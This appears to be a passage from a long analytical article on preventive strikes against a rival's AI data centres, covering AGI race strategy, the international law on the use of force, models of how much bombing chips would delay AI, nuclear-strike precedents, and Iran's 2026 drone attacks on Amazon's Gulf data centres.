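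### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Aschenbrenner and Stokes disagree about the premise that the rest of the argument depends on. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", because the loser can still destroy it. It also argues that if AGI undermines deterrence, the race is dangerous whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

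The first possibility removes most of the reason for preventive war. A Chinese AGI might make China richer and strengthen its armed forces, which would be bad for the United States, but governments do not usually start wars with nuclear powers to prevent economic growth. James Fearon also doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody can rule out the drones Aschenbrenner described, but nobody had built them when he wrote, and an enemy would also have years to prepare for them.

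The second possibility gives the attacker a real motive but makes the attack riskier. To prevent a Chinese AGI from neutralising nuclear weapons, the United States would have to strike before China had the AGI. China's nuclear forces would then be intact, and the United States would not yet have an AGI that might protect it from them.

An advantage must also last to be worth a war. Stokes describes a fourth phase in which both countries have AGI, which suggests that a lead may be temporary. It could be permanent if AGI sped up AI research enough to keep the leading country ahead, as advocates of MAIM fear. Frelinger and Mueller think that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Leaders could go to war because of that expectation even if it is false.

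### Recognising the moment

A preventive strike has to come late enough for the evidence to be convincing and early enough to make a difference. There may be no such time with AGI. Stokes writes that its emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case his four phases would have no clear boundaries. A president could not then tell whether China was about to reach AGI or had reached it months earlier.

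Players faced this difficulty in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a policy exercise about a Chinese "moonshot" to reach AGI. They had to judge whether the technical claims implied by China's timetable were true, while an American company with an obvious interest in being believed made its own claims in a request for government support. Players also debated how exactly American security would suffer if China reached AGI first, which the case for striking takes for granted. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to remove obstacles for AI companies.

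False alarms are a particular problem when the real event is rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that China is about to build AGI, that American intelligence would notice this 80% of the time, and that it would wrongly report it in 10% of the other years. Over a hundred years, there would be 4 correct warnings and about 9.5 false ones, so any given warning would have only about a 30% chance of being correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to about 81%, but a president who attacked in response to a warning would still have almost a one in five chance of bombing a nuclear power by mistake.

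In September, Stokes asked for better intelligence, which would help even a government that had ruled out force. But the agencies would be looking for signs of an ability that no one has yet defined precisely, and a country that knew what they were looking for would have strong reason to hide it.

### Attacking a nuclear power

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the press that a strike would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. Stokes also acknowledges the risk of war, but he and Hartung disagree about whether it could ever be worth taking.

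Nuclear powers can fight without using nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India fired missiles at air bases and other targets inside Pakistan, Pakistan hit back, and the fighting ended after four days. But an American president could not count on China to answer a limited strike with a limited one. India was responding to a terrorist attack and was not trying to deny Pakistan a technology that would decide its future. If AGI is as valuable as advocates of a strike assume, Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to fight for it, and they would expect further attacks whenever they rebuilt.

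The retaliation Hu proposes could escalate, because Americans who saw an intercontinental missile approaching would not know that it carried a conventional warhead and would have perhaps half an hour to decide what to do. Hu does not speak for the Chinese armed forces, and his post was an attempt at deterrence, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. But a planner could not safely assume that China would spare the American mainland if its own were attacked.

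In 1963 and 1964, US officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb. Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first nuclear weapon a month later. The United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China ever since. Supporters of a strike today can object that AGI might let one country neutralise every other country's nuclear weapons, which having a bomb did not. But China could now respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which it could not have done in 1964.

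### The law on resorting to force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. China would veto any Security Council resolution authorising an American strike, so the strike would be lawful only as self-defence under Article 51.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state can act in self-defence. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say an armed attack must already have begun. Others rely on an older standard from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers take this to mean that a state can strike an enemy that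 is about to attack.

The United States has argued for a looser test, under which it also matters whether the defender is likely to get another chance to prevent the attack. This is the best legal argument for a preventive strike on AI, since supporters of such a strike say the chance to stop a rival would be brief. But even the looser test requires that somebody is planning an attack. China could train the model without having decided to attack, so an American government would have to predict that China was about to reach AGI, that AGI would give it a decisive military advantage, and that it would then choose to attack.

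Past decisions also weigh against a right to strike first. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. If a country can enlarge its army without giving its neighbours a right to attack, it can also train an AI model without giving them one. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

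Self-defence must also be necessary, and Stokes's list of diplomatic and other non-military options would make it hard for the United States to claim that it had no alternative to force. His scenario exercise does not raise this problem, because the Charter allows governments to plan. But it forbids threats of force, so an official ultimatum to stop training or face airstrikes could be unlawful even if no strike followed.

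Legal objections have not always restrained great powers. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 although most international lawyers thought they lacked the Security Council's authority. But if the United States struck Chinese data centres, China would have suffered an armed attack and could claim the right of self-defence that the United States had lacked. Japan, South Korea and other allies that host American forces would then have to decide whether to let those forces fight from their territory.

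## What destroying chips and data centres would achieve

A lawful strike that hit its targets and started no war would still be pointless if the victim soon replaced what it had lost. People who want to enforce a ban, deter a rival or strike first all expect a country that loses its chips to stop developing dangerous AI, or at least to fall far behind. No government has tried to stop another country's AI development by bombing it, so this expectation has not been tested directly. Iran had other aims when it hit data centres in the Gulf. The evidence consists of arithmetic, forecasts and the record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

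### Losing 90% of a growing stock

Companies add AI chips so quickly that most of the compute that will exist in a few years does not exist yet, so an attack now cannot destroy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. It adds 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. An enemy destroys 90 of the original 100 units but leaves the chip factories alone, so the planned deliveries continue. After t years the country has 100 × 2^t − 90 units, which means it is back to 100 in about 11 months.

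| Years after the attack | Stock without the attack | Stock with the attack | Time behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The last column shows how much earlier the country would have had the same stock without the attack. The country always has 90 fewer units than it would have had, but by the third year that shortfall is only about a ninth of the stock it would have had.

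If the enemy also destroys 90% of every later delivery, the country has a tenth of its planned stock at any time and stays 40 months behind schedule for as long as the bombing continues. But this smaller stock still doubles every year, and it reaches 100 units 40 months after the first attack. Years of bombing at this rate would delay an AI system that needs a given amount of compute, but not prevent it.

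### A model of American and Chinese strikes

In 2026 an analyst made a similar calculation with forecasts of American and Chinese compute. The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed to build an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and the amount needed to build superintelligence. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles with the same chips.

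The forecast of world compute comes from Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The estimate of how compute speeds up the development of better methods comes from the AI Futures Project, which published that scenario. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the date of the attack, because the analyst expects the United States to close some of the routes by which Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent foreign chips. The model then removes between 50% and 90% of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches each milestone.

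| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either existing compute or the capacity to make new chips | Very little from destroying existing compute; a much longer delay from stopping production, but mainly if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both, once | Not much more delay at best, but later attacks remain more effective |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new compute that arrives each month | The longest delay |

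The analyst roughly estimates that strikes would delay AI by one to five years. No scenario gave a delay of more than three years for strikes in the last year before superintelligence. By then the leading country has installed most of the chips it needs, and AI systems are helping to improve training methods.

These figures assume a successful attack. The share of compute destroyed is an input to the model, which leaves out air defences, failed missions and the war that might follow. Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted that either country could reach all the relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. The estimate of one to five years is therefore better read as the effect of a successful campaign than as a forecast.

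### What the defender can do with the surviving chips

A country's chips normally belong to many companies, and many of them are used to serve customers. Suppose the leading AI company in the example owns 20 of the country's 100 units and uses 10 for customers and 10 for research. After the attack, the whole country has 10 units. If the government takes over 9 of them and gives them to the leading company for research alone, the company has almost as much research compute as before. If the attack had destroyed only half the country's chips, taking over the same share of the remainder would give the company 45 units for research, more than four times what it had.

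The strike model includes a policy of this kind, which gives nine-tenths of the surviving and future compute to the leading company's research. The policy nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. When the attacker only interrupts chip production, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

But the government could have done this without an attack. If it had already collected 90 units for its leading company, losing 90% of them would leave 9, and there would be few left elsewhere for it to take over. CSIS expects China to centralise its compute anyway, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to American ones. If China did so before a strike, the delay might be longer than in the model. Centralising compute would also take chips away from businesses and public services that had come to depend on them, so a government might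 not go as far as it does in the model.

The surviving chips would be spread across many sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips combine their changes to the model after every step, which is slow over long distances. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. A team at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that one such method performed as well as ordinary training on small language models, with 500 times less communication. Google also trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, though with fast links between them.

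The strike model uses national totals and does not account for whether scattered chips can work together. If distributed training proves inefficient for the largest AI models, the real delay will be longer than estimated. But a government could still divide much of the work among scattered chips, since AI researchers run many small, independent experiments.

### Which assumptions matter most

A strike would cause a longer delay if compute were growing more slowly. If the stock in the example grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the country would need about 19 months to regain its old level, not 11. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. Its projection adds a year of lead time for every further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock. However, laboratories could keep increasing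 training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. After an attack, they could also give training a larger share of the chips they had left.

Better training methods help the defender. Scher and colleagues cited a rate of improvement that cuts the computation needed for training to a third every year. At that rate, better methods would make up for the loss of 90% of a country's chips in about 25 months, even if the country never replaced any of them. If chip deliveries also continued, the country in the example would regain its old effective compute in six and a half months.

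But researchers also need chips to test new methods. Some forecasters treat the compute available for experiments as the only limit on developing those methods. If they are right, an attack on chips would slow that work too. The strike model includes some of this effect, but the delay would be longer if progress depends more on experiments than the model assumes, and shorter if it depends less.

How much time a late attack would gain depends most on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after a company fully automates its research, if people go as fast as possible. At a steady pace, effective compute would grow tenfold every two months, enough to make up for losing 90% of the chips. But a company that had just lost most of its chips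 would progress more slowly, and the millionfold figure is a guess about something nobody has seen. The strike model relies on forecasters who also expect rapid acceleration. If progress stays gradual, a late attack could gain more than three years.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. A country that lost 90% of its compute and could not replace it would therefore fall about one to two years behind. This rule of thumb is not an independent measurement, but it suggests that the lower end of the model's range does not depend on unusual assumptions.

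The model also assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever its original schedule requires. Private investors might refuse to finance data centres that an enemy had just shown it would bomb, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Without government money, the delay could be much longer. A frightened government might instead shorten the delay by spending more than the companies had planned. Calculation cannot show which is more likely, but governments have faced a similar choice after attacks on their nuclear programmes.

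### What happened to nuclear programmes

Supporters of preventive strikes often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, after which Iraq never built a nuclear bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a declassified US assessment from that August. In it, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb. The raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear companies, and its programme became secret.

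Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

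Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) adds that Iraq built Osirak to gain knowledge it could use later in a more suitable reactor, not to produce plutonium for weapons. Israel had destroyed a real step towards a bomb, but a less direct one than many people believed. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the strike, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Iraq's nuclear programme. The strike model makes a similar assumption about a defender that keeps racing.

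Israel's attack on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is a better example for supporters of force. 19FortyFive, a defence website, counts it as a success. The reactor was nearly ready to operate, and nobody found the other plants that Syria would have needed to make a bomb. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so nobody can know what its government would have done without the war.

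*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the most important facilities were. The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by the same researchers, counts only the Israeli attacks on Iraq and Syria as peacetime strikes.

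Both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and depended on foreign help. After the 1981 raid, France refused to keep helping Iraq. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected strikes on Iran to be less successful, because Iran had spread out its facilities, needed fewer foreign suppliers and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). So far this contradicts the expectation of quick rebuilding. But American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026, so repeated attacks may explain the pause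 better than the first strikes do.

Inspectors also know much less about Iran than they did. The IAEA used to inspect Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 it still could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium close to bomb grade, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, describes an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began before they could go, and nobody has inspected the plant since. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Although none of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, outsiders cannot say how long the strikes delayed one, and they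 would find it harder to notice if Iran resumed the work in secret.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the results of a strike depend on how advanced the programme is. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, whereas an advanced one has the knowledge to rebuild quickly and influential people who want to continue. The United States and China both have advanced AI programmes, with thousands of experienced researchers and large companies that depend on the technology.

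AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that help the defender. Ordinary businesses buy AI chips, so the supply grows without any decision to build a weapon, while a reactor of the kind Israel destroyed has few commercial buyers. Training methods also improve much faster than methods of making plutonium did. The closest counterpart to Iran's missing uranium is a trained model, a file of numbers that can survive the destruction of the computers that produced it if someone has kept a copy elsewhere. Even an enemy that can steal the file can never be sure of having destroyed every copy.

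However, AI developers depend on very few suppliers of advanced chips, as Iraq depended on France for its reactor. A country that lost both its chips and its access to those suppliers would recover slowly, and export controls already limit Chinese developers' access. Judging by the nuclear record, force is therefore most likely to work against a newcomer that buys everything abroad, and least likely to work against the countries now closest to AGI.

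### What a short delay would be worth

A delay of a year or two matters most to a country that is only months behind. If China were about to reach AGI first, as in the case Stokes considers, a successful American strike might let the United States overtake it. The advantage would last only if China could not retaliate in kind. If each country destroyed 90% of the other's compute, both would be delayed but their relative strength would not change. The analyst who built the strike model thinks a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more targets much further from home and would damage its own supply of imported chips. That makes a one-sided American strike look more useful, but it weakens the claim that mutual sabotage already restrains both countries. A state that expects to lose only a year or two also has less reason to be deterred, given the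 value of winning.

For people who fear extinction, a delay is useful mainly if someone makes AI safer in the meantime. Suppose a strike gains two years and safety researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving the problem. The strike then has about a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Suppose also, as in the invented cases for enforcing a ban, that the intelligence is 90% reliable and the expected loss from war is 200 million lives. Someone who puts the danger from the system at 10% would expect the strike to save 72 million of the world's 8 billion people, fewer than the war would be expected to kill. Someone who puts it at 95% would expect the strike to save 684 million and could still favour it.

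A two-year delay has some value even if nobody solves the problem, because people would live two years longer. Assuming the same reliability, that delay is worth about 14 billion years of life to someone who thinks the danger is 95%, and 1.4 billion to someone who thinks it is 10%. If the victims of a war would each have lived another 40 years, the expected loss from the war is 8 billion years, so the strike is worth the risk only to someone who puts the danger above about 56%. The threshold is about 28% if the calculation counts lives instead of years and treats the benefit as the chance that researchers solve the problem.

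A delay caused by bombing would probably be worse for safety research than an equally long delay under an agreement. Besides hiding its AI projects, the attacked country might put them under military control and value weapons above caution. Its researchers could hardly work with the attacking country's on a shared danger. A strike might be more useful if a specific safety measure or an agreement needed only a few more months, but the attack could easily destroy that agreement.

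Early attacks gain the most time in the strike model, but they come before there is good evidence that a system is dangerous. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same problem in the nuclear cases, where the attacks that caused a delay came well before the threat was imminent and were therefore the least legitimate under international law.

In the model, the length of the delay depends mostly on how quickly the defender can replace its chips. Governments can slow replacement without an attack by refusing to sell chips and the machines that make them. RAND expects China to remain a close second despite American export controls, which suggests that one country's controls have a limited effect. A coalition of all the main suppliers could slow replacement much more, and it could lift the restrictions if the restricted country agreed to inspections.

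## Data centres as targets in the war with Iran

Iran bombed working data centres in 2026, but its aim was not to slow AI development. The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing and storage to other companies. Reuters called the attack the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

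### The damage and the recovery

At first AWS reported only that "objects" had hit a site and caused "sparks and fire". About 60 of its services were failing in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Fortune (2026) reported that by late on 2 March the company had acknowledged direct hits on two sites in the UAE and damage to one in Bahrain, where a drone had landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

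Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working in the UAE. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organisation, names the taxi and delivery platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software provider Snowflake among the companies affected.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, and keeps the zones far enough apart that a single accident should not disable them all. A customer with copies in several zones can normally keep operating if one fails. The first attacks badly damaged two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March, and an Iranian strike on 1 April damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud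 centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). AWS later said that the damage in Bahrain was more than its system of zones could withstand.

At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain network, one of the UAE zones, or any data that customers had kept only there. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) adds that the company will next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

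The damage affected AWS's customers much less than its buildings. AWS began advising customers to move their systems out of Bahrain after the first damage in March, and most had done so before a second zone failed in April, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Others recovered from backups. Training a leading AI model would be harder to move, because its developer would need thousands of spare chips, whereas a bank or a taxi company needs only ordinary rented servers.

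Other reported strikes are less certain. On 2 April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that controls most of its missiles, claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's facility in Bahrain. bne IntelliNews, which reported the claims in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, could not verify either. On 21 July the IRGC said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. This claim had not been independently confirmed when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. AWS's September account traces the loss of the Bahrain region to March and April, so any missiles that hit it in July hit a region already out of service.

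Data centres inside Iran may also have been attacked. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) says that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX cites only civil society reports for the same information, and these link one of the sites to the IRGC. This is much weaker evidence than Amazon's statements about its own buildings.

### What Iran said it was doing

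Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The suspicion had some basis. Amazon is one of four companies sharing a contract to supply cloud computing to the American armed forces, and Buzatu (2026) notes in *Bombing Clouds* that American operations in Iran reportedly used AI to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. None of this shows that the armed forces used these particular buildings. American rules normally keep military data inside the United States or on its bases, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the strikes, found no public report of an exception for the Gulf sites.

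Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure". It covered about 30 sites with ties to six American companies, including Nvidia, Google and Palantir. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies, including Apple, Meta, Boeing, JP Morgan and the Emirati AI company G42. It set a deadline for the following evening and threatened to attack a facility for every further assassination in Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The IRGC called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". Amazon was not on the list, but its Bahrain site was hit the next day.

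Iran also threatened to annihilate Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre that OpenAI is developing in Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*. Such a site is closer to what Yudkowsky and Stokes have in mind than a cloud facility that serves banks and taxi apps.

Iran gave different reasons over time for targeting data centres, which by July had become a general target for retaliation. It cited intelligence support in March and assassinations a few weeks later. Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026) reports that, for the strike it claimed in July, the IRGC cited an American attack the day before on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin.

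### Rezaei's warning to the American economy

Mohsen Rezaei renewed the threat in an interview that CNN published on 29 November, saying that if President Trump resumed the war, Iran could strike data centres that American companies were building in the region. Rezaei commanded the IRGC from 1981 to 1997 and in August became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy. At the time of the interview, an agreement signed in June had failed to end the conflict, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

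"The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. He predicted a "massive collapse" of American financial markets and a crisis "even worse than the 1929 crisis" that would hit every American family's savings. He did not name a site or say that anyone had ordered an attack. That decision would belong to Iran's supreme leader. Some Americans on social media jokingly offered him data centres in the United States as targets, although he had spoken only of the region.

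Experts whom CNN interviewed for a follow-up on 1 December doubted that such attacks could cause a crash on that scale, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*. The Gulf states might suffer more, since they are investing heavily in AI to depend less on oil and gas. Gulf News' *Tehran raises stakes with data centre threat* points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for his forecast and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States, which is far from Iranian drones, to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030.

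The sums involved also make a crash unlikely. If Iran destroyed all of Stargate's $30 billion site, the loss would equal about 4% of the roughly $700 billion that American companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Rezaei's forecast makes more sense if it is about investors' confidence, because hopes for AI have driven much of the recent rise in American share prices, and a fall in those prices can cost investors many times the price of a building. But an attack in the Gulf would have to convince investors that AI companies everywhere were worth much less, and it is hard to see why it would. Delayed projects and higher insurance costs in the region are far more likely.

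### A different reason to attack

Yudkowsky fears what someone might create in a data centre, while MAIM and the most extreme of Stokes's options rest on fear of a rival's dominance. Iran's statements express neither fear. The IRGC objected to AI as a weapon it believed its enemies were already using, much as it might have objected to satellites.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran's attacks fit a policy of restoring deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs. Iran also hit an aluminium producer in the UAE and the gas company QatarEnergy, which suggests that it did not attack the data centres out of fear that AI would escape human control.

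Rezaei's threat was deterrence by punishment, as in MAIM's harsher versions, but he wanted to deter a war, not an AI project. It was easier to believe than most threats in the AI debate because Iran had already carried out such attacks.

The difference in aims changes what counts as success. Someone who bombs a data centre to stop superintelligence has failed if the owner trains the same model elsewhere six months later. Iran's attacks could succeed even if the computing moved elsewhere. Amazon's customers moved to other regions, but Amazon still lost the buildings, and at least one British operator, Pure DC, paused all investment in the region after one of its sites was damaged. By Iran's standard the attacks partly worked, though they did not keep the United States from striking Iran again in July.

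### When a data centre is a lawful target

Lawyers have disagreed since March about whether the strikes on Amazon's data centres broke the law on conduct in war. That law binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so the answer does not depend on whether a state was entitled to resort to force. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targets, but customary law binds them to much the same rules.

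Every object in a war is either civilian or a military objective, and armies may attack only military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a commercial data centre is a military objective depends mainly on its use, meaning what it does now, and its purpose, meaning what its owner or an army intends it to do. A building that processes intelligence or runs a targeting system for an army would qualify. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. A building where engineers once trained a military AI does not qualify on that basis if it no longer has any part in the war.

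An attacker must establish what a building is used for before striking it and, if in doubt, treat it as civilian. The explanation on Iranian state television is therefore a poor justification, because an army may not attack a building to learn its use.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The law scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, the military use makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Just Security describes two views of what belongs in that comparison, one held by the United States and Israel and another whose best-known supporter is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

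| Foreseeable harm from bombing a shared data centre | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries in or near the building | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths because a hospital loses a critical service | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of civilian servers inside the building | Does not count | Counts |
| People cannot use their banking apps for a while | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm |

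Lawyers also dispute whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage to an object. Both views include the most serious case, harm to hospital patients, but an attacker has to consider only harm that it can foresee. Cloud companies seldom disclose which customers use which building, so an attacker might not know that a hospital depends on the one it strikes. Backups reduce the expected harm to patients, but they also reduce the military advantage of an attack, because an army with copies elsewhere loses little when one site is destroyed.

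Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes and that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. They found no sign that the Gulf sites served a military purpose. Even if the sites did, they argue, bombing them might be indiscriminate, because a drone cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. Just Security agrees that the attacks were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but finds too little public information to tell whether they had any. Under the American view, an attack on a shared data centre could be lawful even if it destroyed every civilian server there.

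Moffet and Travers make a stronger case about the facts than about shared buildings. If the whole of a shared building is a military objective, it is a lawful target for a drone, and the harm to civilians becomes a matter of proportionality. But Iran has published nothing to show that the armed forces used the Amazon sites, and if it did not have enough evidence to satisfy even itself that they did, it should have treated the sites as civilian.

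SMEX wants data centres never to be lawful targets. It also asks governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets, which implies that they can become lawful targets under existing law.

Defending states must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under their control from attacks. Moffet and Travers compare running military systems in a shared data centre to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea keeps sensitive defence data in a separate centre, so a North Korean attack on that centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces abilities that state-owned centres could not. This may be true, but civilians who use the same clouds bear part of the risk.

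The same rules would apply to a state that bombed a data centre because it feared AI. Training a model that might escape human control does not contribute to military action, however dangerous the model is, so the data centre would normally remain civilian. An attacker could argue that an enemy's armed forces will use the finished system, but according to Just Security such future use must be almost certain, which is hard to show for an AI that nobody has built. Under these rules, fear of a rival's army is therefore a better argument for an attack than fear of human extinction, though people who fear extinction believe far more is at stake.

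### Whether the attacks set a precedent

SMEX called the strikes a possible "dangerous new precedent". They probably did not break a taboo, because few earlier wars took place within reach of large commercial data centres, so states had rarely had the chance to refrain from attacking them. Iran's reasoning for choosing this new type of target was also old, since states had already bombed civilian communications. In 1999 NATO hit the headquarters of Serbian state television, killing 16 people, and the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided not to open an investigation.

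According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, armed forces will probably keep targeting AWS data centres because so much of a modern country's military and civilian life depends on them. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such strikes can spread a conflict to new countries. Iran's bombardment did bring the UAE and Bahrain into an armed conflict with Iran, but it also hit many other targets there, so the strikes on data centres were at most a small part of the cause.

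The attacks have also been cited in the debate about competition in AI as examples of how to weaken a rival's AI, although Iran meant them to make the war more damaging for its opponents. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how states might build up their own AI power or degrade an adversary's by acting on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. They cite Iran's drone strikes as an example of doing so by direct force. TechRadar mentioned the same strikes in its article about bombing China.

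Both works cite Iran's attacks as evidence that data centres can be bombed, but neither claims that the attacks give anyone else a right to do so. The evidence is weaker for China and the United States, which have far more data centres than Bahrain.

The clearest practical effect so far is on how Gulf states build data centres. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data centre project and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. Such buildings would offer the same protection against an attack motivated by fear of the AI inside them.

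## Anti-technology politics and opposition to data centres

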